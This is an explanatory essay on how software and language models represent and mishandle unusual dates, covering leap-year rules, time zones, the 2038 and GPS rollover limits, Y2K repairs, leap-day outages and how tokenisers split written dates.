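# How software and learned models handle unusual and boundary dates

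## How software and learned models represent dates

Computers attach dates to payments, medical records, train tickets and log files, and nearly all of these dates cause no trouble. The exceptions include boundary dates, on which a storage format or calendar rule reaches a limit. Programmers know many of these years ahead, such as 29 February, 1 January 2000 and 19 January 2038. In a conventional program, where a person wrote out the steps, a fault on such a date usually traces back to a particular line of code or format.

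Learned models are also programs, but nobody writes their rules for dates. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's output fits a body of examples, and this fitting determines how the model handles dates. A learned model has its own boundary dates because its examples end somewhere, and a wrong answer beyond that point usually looks just like a right one. Whether the old date faults can recur in learned models depends first on the calendar rules, and then on the form in which each kind of system receives a date.

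### The calendar and the clock

The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* gives the Gregorian rule. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, 1900 was not, and 2100 will not be. The exception keeps the calendar closer to the cycle of the seasons, which takes about 365.2422 days. The older Julian calendar had a leap day every fourth year and averaged 365.25 days, so by the sixteenth century the start of spring had moved from 23 March to 11 March. The Gregorian rule drops three leap days every 400 years, which leaves 97 and an average year of 365.2425 days.

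The leap-year rule takes one line of code. *Date and Time on the Internet* (Klyne and Newman, 2002), the standard for timestamps in internet protocols, gives it in C as `year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0)`, where `%` is the remainder after division. A comment above the line says that the year must have four digits. Two digits are not enough because the code treats "00" as a leap year, which is right for 2000 but wrong for 1900 and 2100.

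That rule is arithmetic and has stood since 1582, but clock time depends on law. Civil time is the time a government sets for a place, normally as an offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the worldwide reference. A time zone is an area that shares an offset and a history of changes to it. An offset need not be a whole number of minutes. Klyne and Newman mention that Dutch law kept the Netherlands 19 minutes and 32.13 seconds ahead of universal time until 1937.

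Daylight saving time changes the UTC offset twice a year. Under the US rules in NIST's *Daylight Saving Time Rules*, local time skips from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. on the second Sunday of March and falls back from 2 a.m. to 1 a.m. on the first Sunday of November, repeating an hour. In New York in 2026, 2:30 a.m. did not occur on 8 March, and 1:30 a.m. occurred twice on 1 November. In *PEP 495*, a design document for the programming language Python, Belopolsky and Peters (2015) call the skipped hour a gap and the repeated hour a fold. Gaps and folds depend on local rules. Most of Arizona does not change its clocks, so 2:30 a.m. on 8 March 2026 did occur in Phoenix.

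No formula can predict changes to daylight saving time, because legislatures make them, sometimes at short notice. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Daylight Saving Time*, the dates in the United States have moved as Congress passed new statutes. Most software therefore looks up the changes in the time zone database, a set of text files that volunteers maintain. *What time is it?* (Mani, Barford and colleagues, 2019) examined 26 years of the database's releases and found 2,283 updates, about 76% of which changed daylight saving rules. About 20% of the updates that affected future times came out 15 days or less before they took effect. In 2015 the Turkish government decided only about three weeks beforehand to postpone a clock change until after an election. Apple released corrected phone software three days before the vote, and many people in Turkey did not know what time it was.

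The ISO week calendar, used mostly by businesses, is part of the international standard ISO 8601. Its weeks run from Monday to Sunday, and each belongs to the year that contains its Thursday, so week 1 is the week with the year's first Thursday. Most ISO years have 52 weeks, but 71 in every 400 have 53. The year in an ISO week date can differ from the ordinary year for a few days around New Year. For example, Monday 30 December 2024 belongs to week 1 of 2025, and Friday 1 January 2027 belongs to week 53 of 2026.

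### Three ways a program holds a date

The most familiar form is text, which people can read but may interpret differently. Klyne and Newman call "10/11/1996" unfit for international exchange because some countries read it as 10 November and others as October 11. Their own format runs from the largest unit to the smallest and ends with the offset from UTC, as in `1996-12-19T16:39:57-08:00`. If all the timestamps have the same offset and precision, sorting them as plain text puts them in chronological order. However, a string can match the date format without being a real date. Software can catch `2026-02-31` only by separately checking the length of February.

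A program can instead store the parts of a date as separate numbers, called fields. The Open Group's *time.h*, part of the standard for Unix-like systems, defines a record with fields for the second, minute, hour, day, month and year, plus a daylight saving flag. It counts months from 0 and years from 1900, so 29 February 2024 becomes year 124, month 1, day 29. Fields make it easy to look up the month of a payment, but changing one can easily produce a date that does not exist. For instance, adding 1 to the year here gives 29 February 2025.

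Software differs in how it handles dates that don't exist. The Open Group's *mktime* (2024) specifies a standard function that converts date and time fields into a count of seconds. The function carries surplus minutes into hours, hours into days and months into years, then carries surplus days into the following month, and finally corrects for the time zone and daylight saving time. It converts 29 February in a common year to 1 March without reporting an error. The programming language Ada is stricter. Its annotated manual, in the chapter *Delay Statements, Duration, and Time*, requires an error for any day that the given month lacks, but it does not require a check for the hour skipped when daylight saving time begins in spring.

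The third form is a count of the time since a fixed moment, called an epoch. Unix systems count seconds from the start of 1 January 1970 in UTC, leaving out leap seconds, which are occasionally added to keep UTC in step with the Earth's rotation. Windows counts units of 100 nanoseconds from 1601, and GPS counts weeks from 6 January 1980. Software can find the time between two counts by subtracting one from the other, without using a calendar. However, it must convert a count before people can read it as a date, and a count can grow too large for its storage, a fault called overflow. A widespread Unix format can hold no number above 2,147,483,647, which it reaches on 19 January 2038.

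The repeated hour shows how the forms differ. Belopolsky and Peters use 1:30 a.m. in New York on 2 November 2014, which happened twice:

| Form | First 1:30 a.m. | Second 1:30 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Text with offset | `2014-11-02T01:30:00-04:00` | `2014-11-02T01:30:00-05:00` |
| Fields, as in C | year 114, month 10, day 2, hour 1, minute 30, daylight flag on | the same, daylight flag off |
| Unix count | 1414906200 | 1414909800 |

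The two counts differ by 3,600 seconds. Only the offset distinguishes the two moments in the text, and only the flag distinguishes them in the fields. In the skipped hour, a person can write 2:30 a.m. on 8 March 2015 as text or as fields, but no Unix count converts back to that time in New York. Python still returns a count, by default the one for 3:30 a.m. The Open Group allows its function to use either 3:30 or 1:30.

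### How a date reaches a learned model

A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, takes in text and generates more by repeatedly predicting the next token, or fragment of text. It receives a date as part of that text, so "29 February 2100" arrives as a few tokens, with no field for the month and no count of seconds unless somebody typed one. If the written date is ambiguous, the input is too. No check rejects 31 February, since any string of characters is acceptable input.

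A forecasting model predicts later values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, from earlier ones. A tabular model predicts an outcome from a row of data, such as whether a borrower will repay given their income, age and the date of the loan. Both work on numbers, so before training someone has to decide which numbers will represent the date, such as the month, the day of the week, or the days since the first record. This encoding limits what the model can distinguish. If the date columns hold only month and day, the model can't tell 1 March 2023 from 1 March 2024, although one was the 60th day of its year and the other the 61st.

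Ordinary date software usually does this conversion, so a tabular model may never receive an impossible date in its original form. Given 31 February 2027, the software either stops with an error or silently converts the date to 3 March. A bug in the date software can therefore corrupt a model's input even when nothing is wrong with the model.

### Training coverage and the year 2100

Training coverage is the range and density of dates and their uses in a model's training data. Range is the simplest part, and the leap-year rule shows why it matters.

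A short version of the leap-year rule makes every year divisible by 4 a leap year. The full rule excludes years ending in 00 unless they are divisible by 400. The two rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only year ending in 00 in that span is 2000, which is divisible by 400. The designers of Ada relied on this fact when they originally limited the language's calendar to those years. Eachus (1996), in *Re: Software Engineering News Brief*, a post to an online discussion of Ada, explained that this was the longest span in which programmers could ignore the exceptions for years ending in 00. A later version extended the range to 2399, in the manual's words "to avoid a year 2100 problem".

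Suppose a retailer trains a model on daily sales from 1990 to 2026. The data contain nine leap days, all of which fit both rules. Another fifty years of records would not help, because the rules next disagree in 2100. A system following the short rule would insert a 29 February that year, making 1 March a Tuesday instead of a Monday, and every weekday after it would also be wrong. Since the data cannot decide between the rules, which one the model follows must depend on how it is built or on a preference in the training procedure for simpler patterns. The model may also have learned neither rule, only a rough pattern in which an extra day appears now and then.

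Older data could break the tie, because 1900 was not a leap year. But few daily series go back that far, and some that do are wrong. Microsoft Excel includes 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, which its makers kept so that files from an earlier spreadsheet program would still work.

Even within the range of dates covered by a model's data, what the model learns about a date depends on how often the date appears and how it is used. Leap days make up 97 of the 146,097 days in a 400-year cycle, about one day in 1,500, so they are rare in the data however long the records run. A date can also appear often without teaching a model anything about the calendar. Climate projections often mention the year 2100, for example, but rarely in connection with the number of days in its February. Placeholder dates, such as 1900-01-01 or 9999-12-31, are a worse case because they are entered to mean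 "unknown" or "never". A database with ten thousand records dated 1900-01-01 may hold no information about 1900. According to the Ada manual, the first year of Ada's date range stayed at 1901 because programs commonly use that value for an unknown time.

A language model can learn the leap-year rule from training text that states it, as well as from dated examples. The U.S. Naval Observatory names 2100 as an exception, and Klyne and Newman give the rule in both words and code. Loose explanations and faulty programs also spread the short version, in which every fourth year is a leap year. A model may therefore be able to state the full rule but follow the short one when handling actual dates, or the reverse, so a test of one ability does not establish the other.

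### Four kinds of input

Dates that cause trouble fall into four kinds, and a single date can belong to more than one.

Some unusual dates are *valid but rare*. The timestamp `1990-12-31T23:59:60Z` is a real leap second, although the 60 in its seconds field looks like a typing error. Any 29 February is also valid but rare. Conventional software may fail on these dates because nobody tested them, and a learned model may fail because its training data held few examples.

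*Boundary* dates fall at a limit that differs from system to system. The year 2038 can break a program that counts seconds in the older Unix format, but it is an ordinary year for one that stores dates as text. For a learned model, the limit may be where its data begins or ends, which its users may not know.

An *invalid* date or time is one that does not exist, such as 31 February, 29 February 2100, or 2:30 a.m. in New York on 8 March 2026. Recognising the last one requires knowing the location and its current daylight saving rules as well as the calendar.

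The fourth kind, dates *later than the training cutoff*, exists only for learned models. The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. A conventional program handles an ordinary Tuesday next spring as easily as one last spring. A language model can still work out where such a date falls in the calendar, since the leap-year rule will not have changed, but it has no record of what happened that day or of any clock-change law passed after the cutoff. Forecasting models are routinely used on such dates, because people build them to predict values for days after the data end.

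## Why conventional software fails at particular dates

A programmer who knows how a system stores dates can often calculate the day on which it will fail. Many date failures are overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space allotted to it. Others come from years written with two digits, or from code that gets a calendar rule wrong.

### Storage limits

In 1964 the designers of an early computer, the PDP-6, allowed 12 bits (binary digits) for the date of each file. The later PDP-10 and its operating system, TOPS-10, kept this format so that old programs would still run. Twelve bits can hold any whole number from 0 to 4095, and the system converted each date to a number like this:

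number = ((year − 1964) × 12 + (month − 1)) × 31 + (day − 1)

The formula allows 31 days for every month, so a year uses 372 numbers. Eleven years use 4,092, which makes 1 January 1975 number 4092 and 4 January number 4095. That was the highest number the format could hold, so it had none for 5 January.

The manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), added three bits, which extended the range to 1 February 2052. It put them in unused parts of existing records to avoid disturbing old programs, so a program had to fetch the date from two places and join the pieces. On one kind of tape, the extra bits were scattered in a format that *Date75 advisory* (1974) calls "too horrible to explain here". The lowest new bit is worth 4,096, or 11 years and 4 days, so a program that ignored it read 5 January 1975 as 1 January 1964. Hoey (1985), in *Software alert*, recalled that date bugs were frequent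 well into the spring of 1975, although programmers had spent tens of person-years on the conversion. He warned of 9 January 1986, when the stored number would reach 8,192 and the second new bit would come into use. He suspected that some hasty patches from 1975 worked only for dates before then.

DEC had warned its customers that these repairs were hard in a memorandum reprinted in the University of Queensland Computer Centre's *Newsletter* (1974). Neither reading through a program nor quickly testing it with the clock set past the limit was enough to find the faults. Some appeared only after the whole system had run for several hours.

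The older Unix format stores time as a count of seconds in 32 bits. One bit holds the sign, which leaves 31 for the size and a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. A second later it typically flips to −2,147,483,648, which converts to 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

Some programs reached the limit more than 30 years early. On 13 May 2006, at 01:27:28 UTC, websites running on the server program AOLserver began to hang. According to *AOLserver Y2038 and bad MaxIdle/MaxOpen configuration examples* (2006), a widely copied configuration told the server to close database connections after 1,000,000,000 seconds, or nearly 32 years. To find the deadline, the server added this figure to the current time:

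1,147,483,648 + 1,000,000,000 = 2,147,483,648

The sum was one more than the format could hold. *Year 2038 Bug Strikes Early* (Mason, 2006) collects messages from the users who traced the fault. They had set the time limit to a huge number to mean "never", because closing a connection to an Oracle database sometimes made the server hang. Entering zero should have switched the limit off, but another bug had once prevented that. One user spent a day looking for a change on his system that might explain the fault, but nothing had changed. Lowering the limit to something like 3,600 seconds fixed the problem.

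Any program that calculates future dates can reach the 2038 limit before 2038. A 20-year loan taken out after January 2018 ends past the limit, as does a 15-year loan taken out after January 2023. One version of Oracle's login software set its browser cookies to expire after 500,000,000 seconds, and some searches in the software began failing on 17 March 2022.

GPS satellites broadcast the week number in 10 bits, so it runs from 0 to 1023 and returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. This happened in August 1999 and April 2019, and will happen again on 20 November 2038. The United States Naval Observatory's *GPS Week Number Rollover* explains that each receiver has to account for the cycles that have already passed. Receivers commonly store a starting week and assume that the present date falls within the 1,024 weeks after it. These receivers fail when that period ends, which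 may not be when the satellites' count returns to zero.

This would explain why, according to *GPS Week Number Rollover* on the US government's GPS website, some equipment failed months before or after the 2019 rollover. The same page warns that a bug in older versions of the timekeeping program GPSD could turn 24 October 2021 into a date in March 2002, which is 1,024 weeks earlier.

New York City's wireless network for emergency and other public services failed on the GPS rollover date, 6 April 2019. Its radio sites used GPS time to stay synchronised. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned, describes how the sites first ran on stored time data and then dropped out one by one overnight. The failure affected about ten city agencies, and the network was not fully back until 17 April. The US Department of Homeland Security had issued a warning a year earlier,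 and corrected receiver software was already on sale. The contractor would have had to visit every site to install it, and Gartner found that nobody had raised this option with the city.

A program can exceed the 32-bit maximum without counting seconds. The malware scanner in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, had version numbers made from a two-digit year, the month, the day and a four-digit serial number. All the numbers for 2021 fitted, but the first for 2022 was 2,201,010,001, which exceeds the maximum of 2,147,483,647. My TechDecisions, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reported that the scanner crashed when it tried to store this number, leaving email stuck in queues. Microsoft's *Email stuck in queue starting from 2022/1/1 00:01:00 UTC+0* lists the fault as affecting every Exchange server that customers ran on their own premises. If the programmers had used the same 32 bits without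 reserving one for negative numbers, the version numbers would have fitted until the end of 2042.

### Two-digit years

Writing 1965 as 65 saved two characters in every date, which mattered when storage was scarce. Thomas (2017) quotes a programmer who wrote such code in the 1960s and 1970s, was proud of the space he or she saved and never imagined the programs would last more than a few years. The code works as long as both dates in a calculation fall in the same century. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it got 00 − 65 = −65. Programs also sorted dates in 2000 before dates in 1999, because 00 is less than 99.

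The thorough repair was to store all four digits, which meant changing every file and every program that read it. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two digits and changed how programs interpreted them. With a pivot year of 20, for example, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Two digits can still represent only 100 years, and Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* points out that each year added at the recent end removes one from the old end. With this pivot, someone born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015.

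Windowing also creates a new date on which software fails. Bennett's *Y2K bug has a 2020 echo* quotes *New Scientist* as reporting that up to 80% of the quick repairs in the 1990s used windowing, often with a window ending around 2020. On 1 January 2020, New York parking meters stopped accepting credit cards. The professional wrestling game *WWE 2K20* stopped working at midnight, according to the *New Scientist* article quoted in Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020). The makers of Splunk, a program that searches computer logs for errors, had found a similar fault in November and corrected it in time.

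The link to the 1990s is clearer in some cases than in others. Sophos quotes the city's transport department as saying the meters' payment software "was configured to end" in January 2020, which is consistent with either a pivot year or an ordinary expiry date. The wrestling game was only a few months old, so it could have contained a 1990s repair only if it reused older code.

Two-digit years can also fail under other calendars. Taiwan's official calendar counts 1912 as year 1, so 2011 was year 100, its first with three digits. Software that keeps only two digits stores 100 as 00, which converts back to 1911. Some older Japanese systems still count years from the start of the Shōwa era and reached year 100 in 2025.

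### The cost and result of the 2000 repairs

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimated that the United States spent $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts worldwide spending at about $300 billion. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put it at nearly £400 billion, roughly twice The Conversation's figure at the exchange rate of the time. The failures that followed were small. The Senate committee knew of hundreds, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. People corrected most of them quickly.

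People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin had argued beforehand that most organisations should fix date faults as they appeared, as they did with other bugs. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, he notes that schools, small businesses and whole countries that did little had little trouble. He also finds almost no peer-reviewed research on whether the spending, including $12 billion in Australia, was worthwhile.

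The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. The CFO argued that many of the less prepared countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Some had also done more than they seemed to. According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, the £1.6 million Italy's government supposedly spent on the whole problem covered only a coordinating body's running costs. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated the repairs made abroad in the last two months of 1999. It added that many organisations had set their clocks back, which hid the problem without removing it.

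The record of failures is also incomplete, because few organisations wanted to publicise their mistakes. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment.

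The committee judged the spending necessary. It was hardly neutral, having pressed for the repairs for nearly two years, but Quiggin wasn't neutral either. The committee's own figures support him on one point. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small computers inside machinery and appliances, to fail, but the prediction fell to 0.001% after tests late in 1999. In a reply to readers, Quiggin accepts that the repairs were important and successful in large organisations whose main systems depended on correct dates.

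It seems that payroll, banking and benefits systems needed the work, but much of the checking of office equipment was wasted. The consultancy IDC estimated at the time that $66–76 billion had been wasted worldwide, Computerworld reported. That is about a quarter of the $300 billion total, although the two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same work.

### Repairs for 2038

The usual fix for the 2038 problem is to store the Unix count in 64 bits, which will last about 292 billion years. Most operating systems for 64-bit computers already do this. 32-bit systems are harder to fix because a wider count changes the layout of every record that contains one, and programs built for the old layout then read the wrong data.

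NetBSD, a Unix-like system, switched to 64-bit time in 2012 and included extra software so that old programs would still run, although they keep the 2038 fault. The related system OpenBSD switched in 2014 without such software, so some old programs could break. Linux gained 64-bit time on 32-bit machines in 2020, and its main programming library, the GNU C Library, followed in August 2021. The change is optional in that library, so somebody has to turn it on and rebuild each program.

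Developers were still fixing 32-bit time code in 2025. That February, the makers of DOSBox-X, which runs old PC software, removed a 32-bit time calculation. FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, kept the 32-bit time count only on older Intel-compatible processors, and dropped support for those processors in version 15.0.

As of 2026, the remaining risk therefore lies mostly in old devices, stored data and individual programs. An iPhone 5 with software from about 2015 will not unlock after the limit. Two common Linux file systems, ext4 and XFS, can store dates until 2446 and 2486 respectively, but only on disks set up with the larger format. The database MariaDB made a simpler change in 2024 and stopped reserving a bit for negative numbers, which postpones the limit in its timestamp columns to 2106. Even on a fully updated computer, a program can copy a 64-bit time into a 32-bit variable.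 Compiling a complete list of these places is practically impossible.

### Calendar rules

Wider storage doesn't fix a program that calculates the wrong date. In a well-documented example, Windows Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, partly failed on 29 February 2012. Azure ran customers' software on virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year. The code calculated the expiry date by adding 1 to the year, which gave 29 February 2013. Since that date doesn't exist, the code could not create the certificate, which caused the program that needed it to shut down.

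Azure's automatic recovery made this worse. The server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the virtual machine, restarted it and waited again. After three failed attempts, or 75 minutes, the management software classified the server as broken. It then moved the server's virtual machines to healthy servers, where restarting them set off the same failure. A safety limit stopped the spread within each cluster of about 1,000 servers.

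Engineers found the bug 2 hours and 38 minutes after it first appeared. They soon blocked customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, which Microsoft had never done before. In their rush to release the fix, they sent seven clusters an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine there, including those that had been working. Microsoft declared all services healthy about 34 hours after the problem began and gave customers of the affected services a 33% credit.

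Adding a year to 29 February has no single right answer, since 28 February and 1 March are both reasonable. A programmer has to choose one, and many still don't realise this. Johnson-Pint's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) records the same certificate fault in the web framework Phoenix.

Subtracting years causes the same trouble. Johnson-Pint cites an online post about a Chinese marriage registration program that checked whether applicants were old enough by changing only the year of the current date. The minimum age is 20 for women and 22 for men. On 29 February 2024, subtracting 20 years gives a real date, but subtracting 22 gives 29 February 2002, which never existed.

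The same leap day stopped card payments at self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand. The machines were down for more than ten hours, according to the *New Zealand Herald* (quoted in Gergely, 2024, *Happy Leap Day!*). The head of Invenco, which supplied the terminals, confirmed a leap-year fault in its software, but the published accounts do not identify the faulty calculation. A leap-day bug also disabled payment terminals at the Swedish supermarket chain ICA that day.

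Software can also fail on 31 December of a leap year, which is day 366. At the start of that day in 1996, all 660 computers controlling an aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point in New Zealand stopped because their program allowed for only 365 days. Five of the cells that hold molten metal overheated beyond repair, at a cost of more than NZ$1 million. Two hours later, at midnight in Tasmania, a smelter there that used the same program also stopped. On 31 December 2000, even after the repairs for the new century, 29 new Norwegian trains did not start. Engineers got them running by setting their clocks back a month.

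Microsoft's Zune music player froze on 31 December 2008, the 366th day of the year, even though its clock code accounted for leap years. To convert a count of days into a year, the code kept subtracting whole years for as long as more than 365 days remained, but it subtracted a leap year only if more than 366 remained. On that date exactly 366 remained, so the loop repeated endlessly without subtracting anything. The players worked again the next day.

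Excel's false 29 February 1900, inherited from the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, also affects the real dates around it. Excel stores a date as a count of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. It gives day 60 to 29 February and day 61 to 1 March, which was really the 60th day of the year. Calculations between dates from 1 March 1900 onwards are correct, but Excel counts one day too many for a period that includes the end of February 1900. It also gets the weekdays in January and February 1900 wrong, making 1 January a Sunday when it was a Monday. The published standard for Excel's file format now includes the error, so programs that read these files have to allow for it.

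Ducklin, in *Serious Security*, explains how the ISO week calendar's separate year numbers lead to wrong dates in Java, a widely used programming language. Programmers specify date formats with letters, where `yyyy` means the ordinary year and `YYYY` means the year of the week. The two are the same on more than 99% of dates. But a program that uses `YYYY` by mistake prints 30 December 2019 as `2020-12-30`, a year late, and 1 January 2021 as `2020-01-01`, a year early. It will print 1 January 2027 as `2026-01-01`.

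### Loud and silent failures

The same mistake can cause a loud failure, which stops the program or produces an error message, or a silent one, which lets the program continue with wrong data. The table shows what happens in four programming languages when code adds 1 to the year of 29 February 2024 and leaves the month and day unchanged.

| Language | Result | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Python | An error: the day is out of range for the month | Loud |
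| C# | An error: the date is outside the permitted range | Loud |
| JavaScript | 1 March 2025 | Silent, if the program needed 28 February |
| C++ with Windows date functions | An error code, with no converted date | Silent, if the program ignores the code |

Failures that stop a program do more visible damage than silent ones, but they are also easier to trace. Azure's software stopped on the first invalid date, and its engineers found the cause the same evening. They could have found it sooner if the program had reported why it shut down and the recovery system had not treated the fault as broken hardware. Microsoft later promised to make such errors surface immediately instead of after a long wait.

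Silent failures can last much longer, particularly if the wrong date looks plausible. Ducklin compares the `YYYY` mistake with writing `DD` for the day of the month. In Java `DD` means the day of the year, so 17 May 2020 becomes `05/138/2020`, and anyone who tests the program outside January will notice. The `YYYY` mistake is much easier to miss because it gives the wrong year with a sensible day and month.

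On 29 February 2024, the Colombian airline Avianca issued boarding passes dated 1 March. Apple's weather app gave the average rainfall for the previous 30 days as zero everywhere, so it described all of that day's rain as above average. Johnson-Pint includes both in his list, but all the confirmed cases he ranks as most serious involve payments or internet connections that stopped working. His list probably understates how common silent failures are, because he relied on public reports and people are more likely to report a broken fuel pump than a wrong average.

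Wrong dates that a program has already saved remain after its code is fixed. After the TOPS-10 conversion, the University of Queensland Computer Centre offered users a separate program, also called DATE75, to repair the wrong dates on their files.

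## How a language model reads a written date

Before a language model reads a date, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The model turns each number into a vector, a long row of values learned in training, and passes the vectors through layers that combine information from different tokens. Because a written date has no separate fields for day, month and year, the model has to use the tokens and their surroundings to work out which digits are the year.

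### Where the tokeniser cuts

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a body of text. A year that appears often in that text may therefore become one token, while a rarer year stays split into several. Many newer tokenisers also limit how many digits a token can hold. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0 (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, *Broken Tokens?*, 2025).

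That rule takes no account of the calendar. In American order without separators, 27 October 1606 is `10271606`, which ideally splits into 10, 27 and 1606. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, list what several tokenisers do with it:

| Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| Qwen and Gemma | 1, 0, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 6 |

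Llama 3 splits `10271606` into 102, 716 and 06, so the token 716 joins the second digit of the day to the first half of the year. Separators prevent a token from combining digits from different parts of the date. Under the same rule, `1606-10-27` becomes 160, 6, -, 10, - and 27, which is twice as many tokens, but only the year is split.

A maker's name is not enough to tell how a model splits numbers into tokens. *Date Fragments* lists DeepSeek as using one token per digit, but the code for the tokeniser library *tiktoken 3.5.1* on docs.rs allows DeepSeek V3 up to three digits per token.

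### An early test of formats

In *DateLogicQA*, Bhatia, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models 190 questions in seven date formats, and four people graded the answers. The models did best with dates like "1616, April 23", answering 57% correctly. They did worst with a year followed by the day of the year, as in `1616/113`, answering 31% correctly.

In one question, an electric car goes on sale on `273/2040` and pre-orders open six months earlier. The first eight months of a leap year have 244 days, so day 273 of 2040 is 29 September and pre-orders open on 29 March. Cohere's Command R+ answered "July 273, 2039", which treats the day of the year as a day of the month and also has the wrong month and year. GPT-4 Turbo answered "March 273, 2040", which has the right month and year but the same impossible day.

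The answer key is also wrong. It gives 30 March, which would be correct if 2040 were not a leap year. The list of formats has the same error, giving 23 April 1616 as day 113 when it was day 114.

*DateLogicQA* averages about 27 questions per format, which is enough to show a large gap but not to explain it. Day-of-year dates are rare in ordinary text and also need a conversion that "April 23" does not.

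### Measuring fragmentation

*Date Fragments* tried to isolate the tokeniser's part by scoring each split against the ideal one. The score, called the date fragmentation ratio, is

F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − B) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses a separator; each is otherwise 0. N is the number of tokens and B is the number in the ideal split. θ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of token counts, so it is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Llama 3 cuts `10271606` into three tokens, the ideal number, but none of them matches an ideal token, so its score is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

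Not all of the published scores follow the formula. Qwen's eight tokens should score 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.65, but the paper prints 0.55, the value without the 0.10 penalty for splitting a component. The authors acknowledge that they did not evaluate the measure rigorously.

They then tested models on 6,500 questions made by rewriting the dates in 1,050 existing ones. The set has three tasks:

- 3,000 questions about facts on a given date, such as which team a footballer played for
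- 1,500 questions asking whether two differently written dates are the same
- 2,000 questions that add or subtract a period of time

GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 97% of a sample of 50. Every model scored at least 88% on matching dates, although a model can earn many of those points by guessing yes or no. Scores ranged from 9% to 53% on the factual questions and from 24% to 65% on arithmetic.

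Accuracy was highest for dates from 2010 to 2025 and lower for earlier and later dates. The table gives accuracy for four models, with the fragmentation ratio of each model's tokeniser in brackets.

| Model | Before 2000 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.5% (0.15) | 73.6% (0.07) | 43.5% (0.25) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% (0.32) | 70.5% (0.22) | 58.2% (0.30) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.0% (0.58) | 67.2% (0.49) | 55.7% (0.58) |
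| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% (0.29) | 50.5% (0.27) | 42.8% (0.30) |

The abstract mentions losses of up to 10 points on unusual dates, but across all the models tested, accuracy fell by 5 to 30 points from present to future dates. Over six models and four periods, accuracy tended to be lower when fragmentation was higher, with a correlation of −0.61 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

These figures also have problems. The paper labels them as results for the factual questions, but GPT-4o-mini's overall score on that task, 53.2%, is lower than its score in every period. They may be averages over all three tasks. Another table, which covers formats, is even less reliable. Its three scores for the model Phi on dates without separators match, to two decimal places, the smallest Qwen model's scores in three different periods. The weaker correlation of −0.42 between fragmentation and accuracy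 across formats therefore deserves little weight.

### Putting the pieces back together

Models answer many questions about fragmented dates correctly, so they must be able to combine the pieces. To find out where this happens, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's vectors at one layer as input. For each period they made 1,000 pairs of dates in different formats. Half of the pairs showed the same date twice. They recorded the first layer at which a probe could separate matching from non-matching pairs with 80% accuracy:

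| Qwen2.5 model | 1600–2010 | 2010–2025 | 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Layer 12 | Never | Layer 12 |
| 1.5 billion | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 15 |
| 3 billion | Layer 8 | Layer 21 | Layer 8 |
| 7 billion | Layer 4 | Layer 17 | Layer 4 |

The authors conclude that larger models reassemble dates earlier. This broadly holds for past and future dates, but not for present ones, where the three larger models all needed nearly 60% of their layers. It is odd that the most familiar dates take longest, but the choice of pairs may explain it. Two different dates drawn from four centuries nearly always have different years, whereas two from 2010 to 2025 share at least the first two digits of the year. A probe could do well on the wide ranges by detecting that the digits differ, before the model has assembled a date.

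A second experiment tested which fragments an answer depends on. The authors replaced individual tokens with unrelated ones and measured how much the probability of the next step fell. When they asked Llama 3 whether `03122025` is a valid date, the highest-scoring path ran from 25 to 220 to 031 and then to "yes". Across 100 dates in six formats, the order mostly varied with the format and did not follow the human order of year, month, day. The path score also includes a bonus for left-to-right order, and the authors did not validate the method. Even if the method is sound, the result describes how a model uses the fragments and does not show that splitting the date causes its mistakes.

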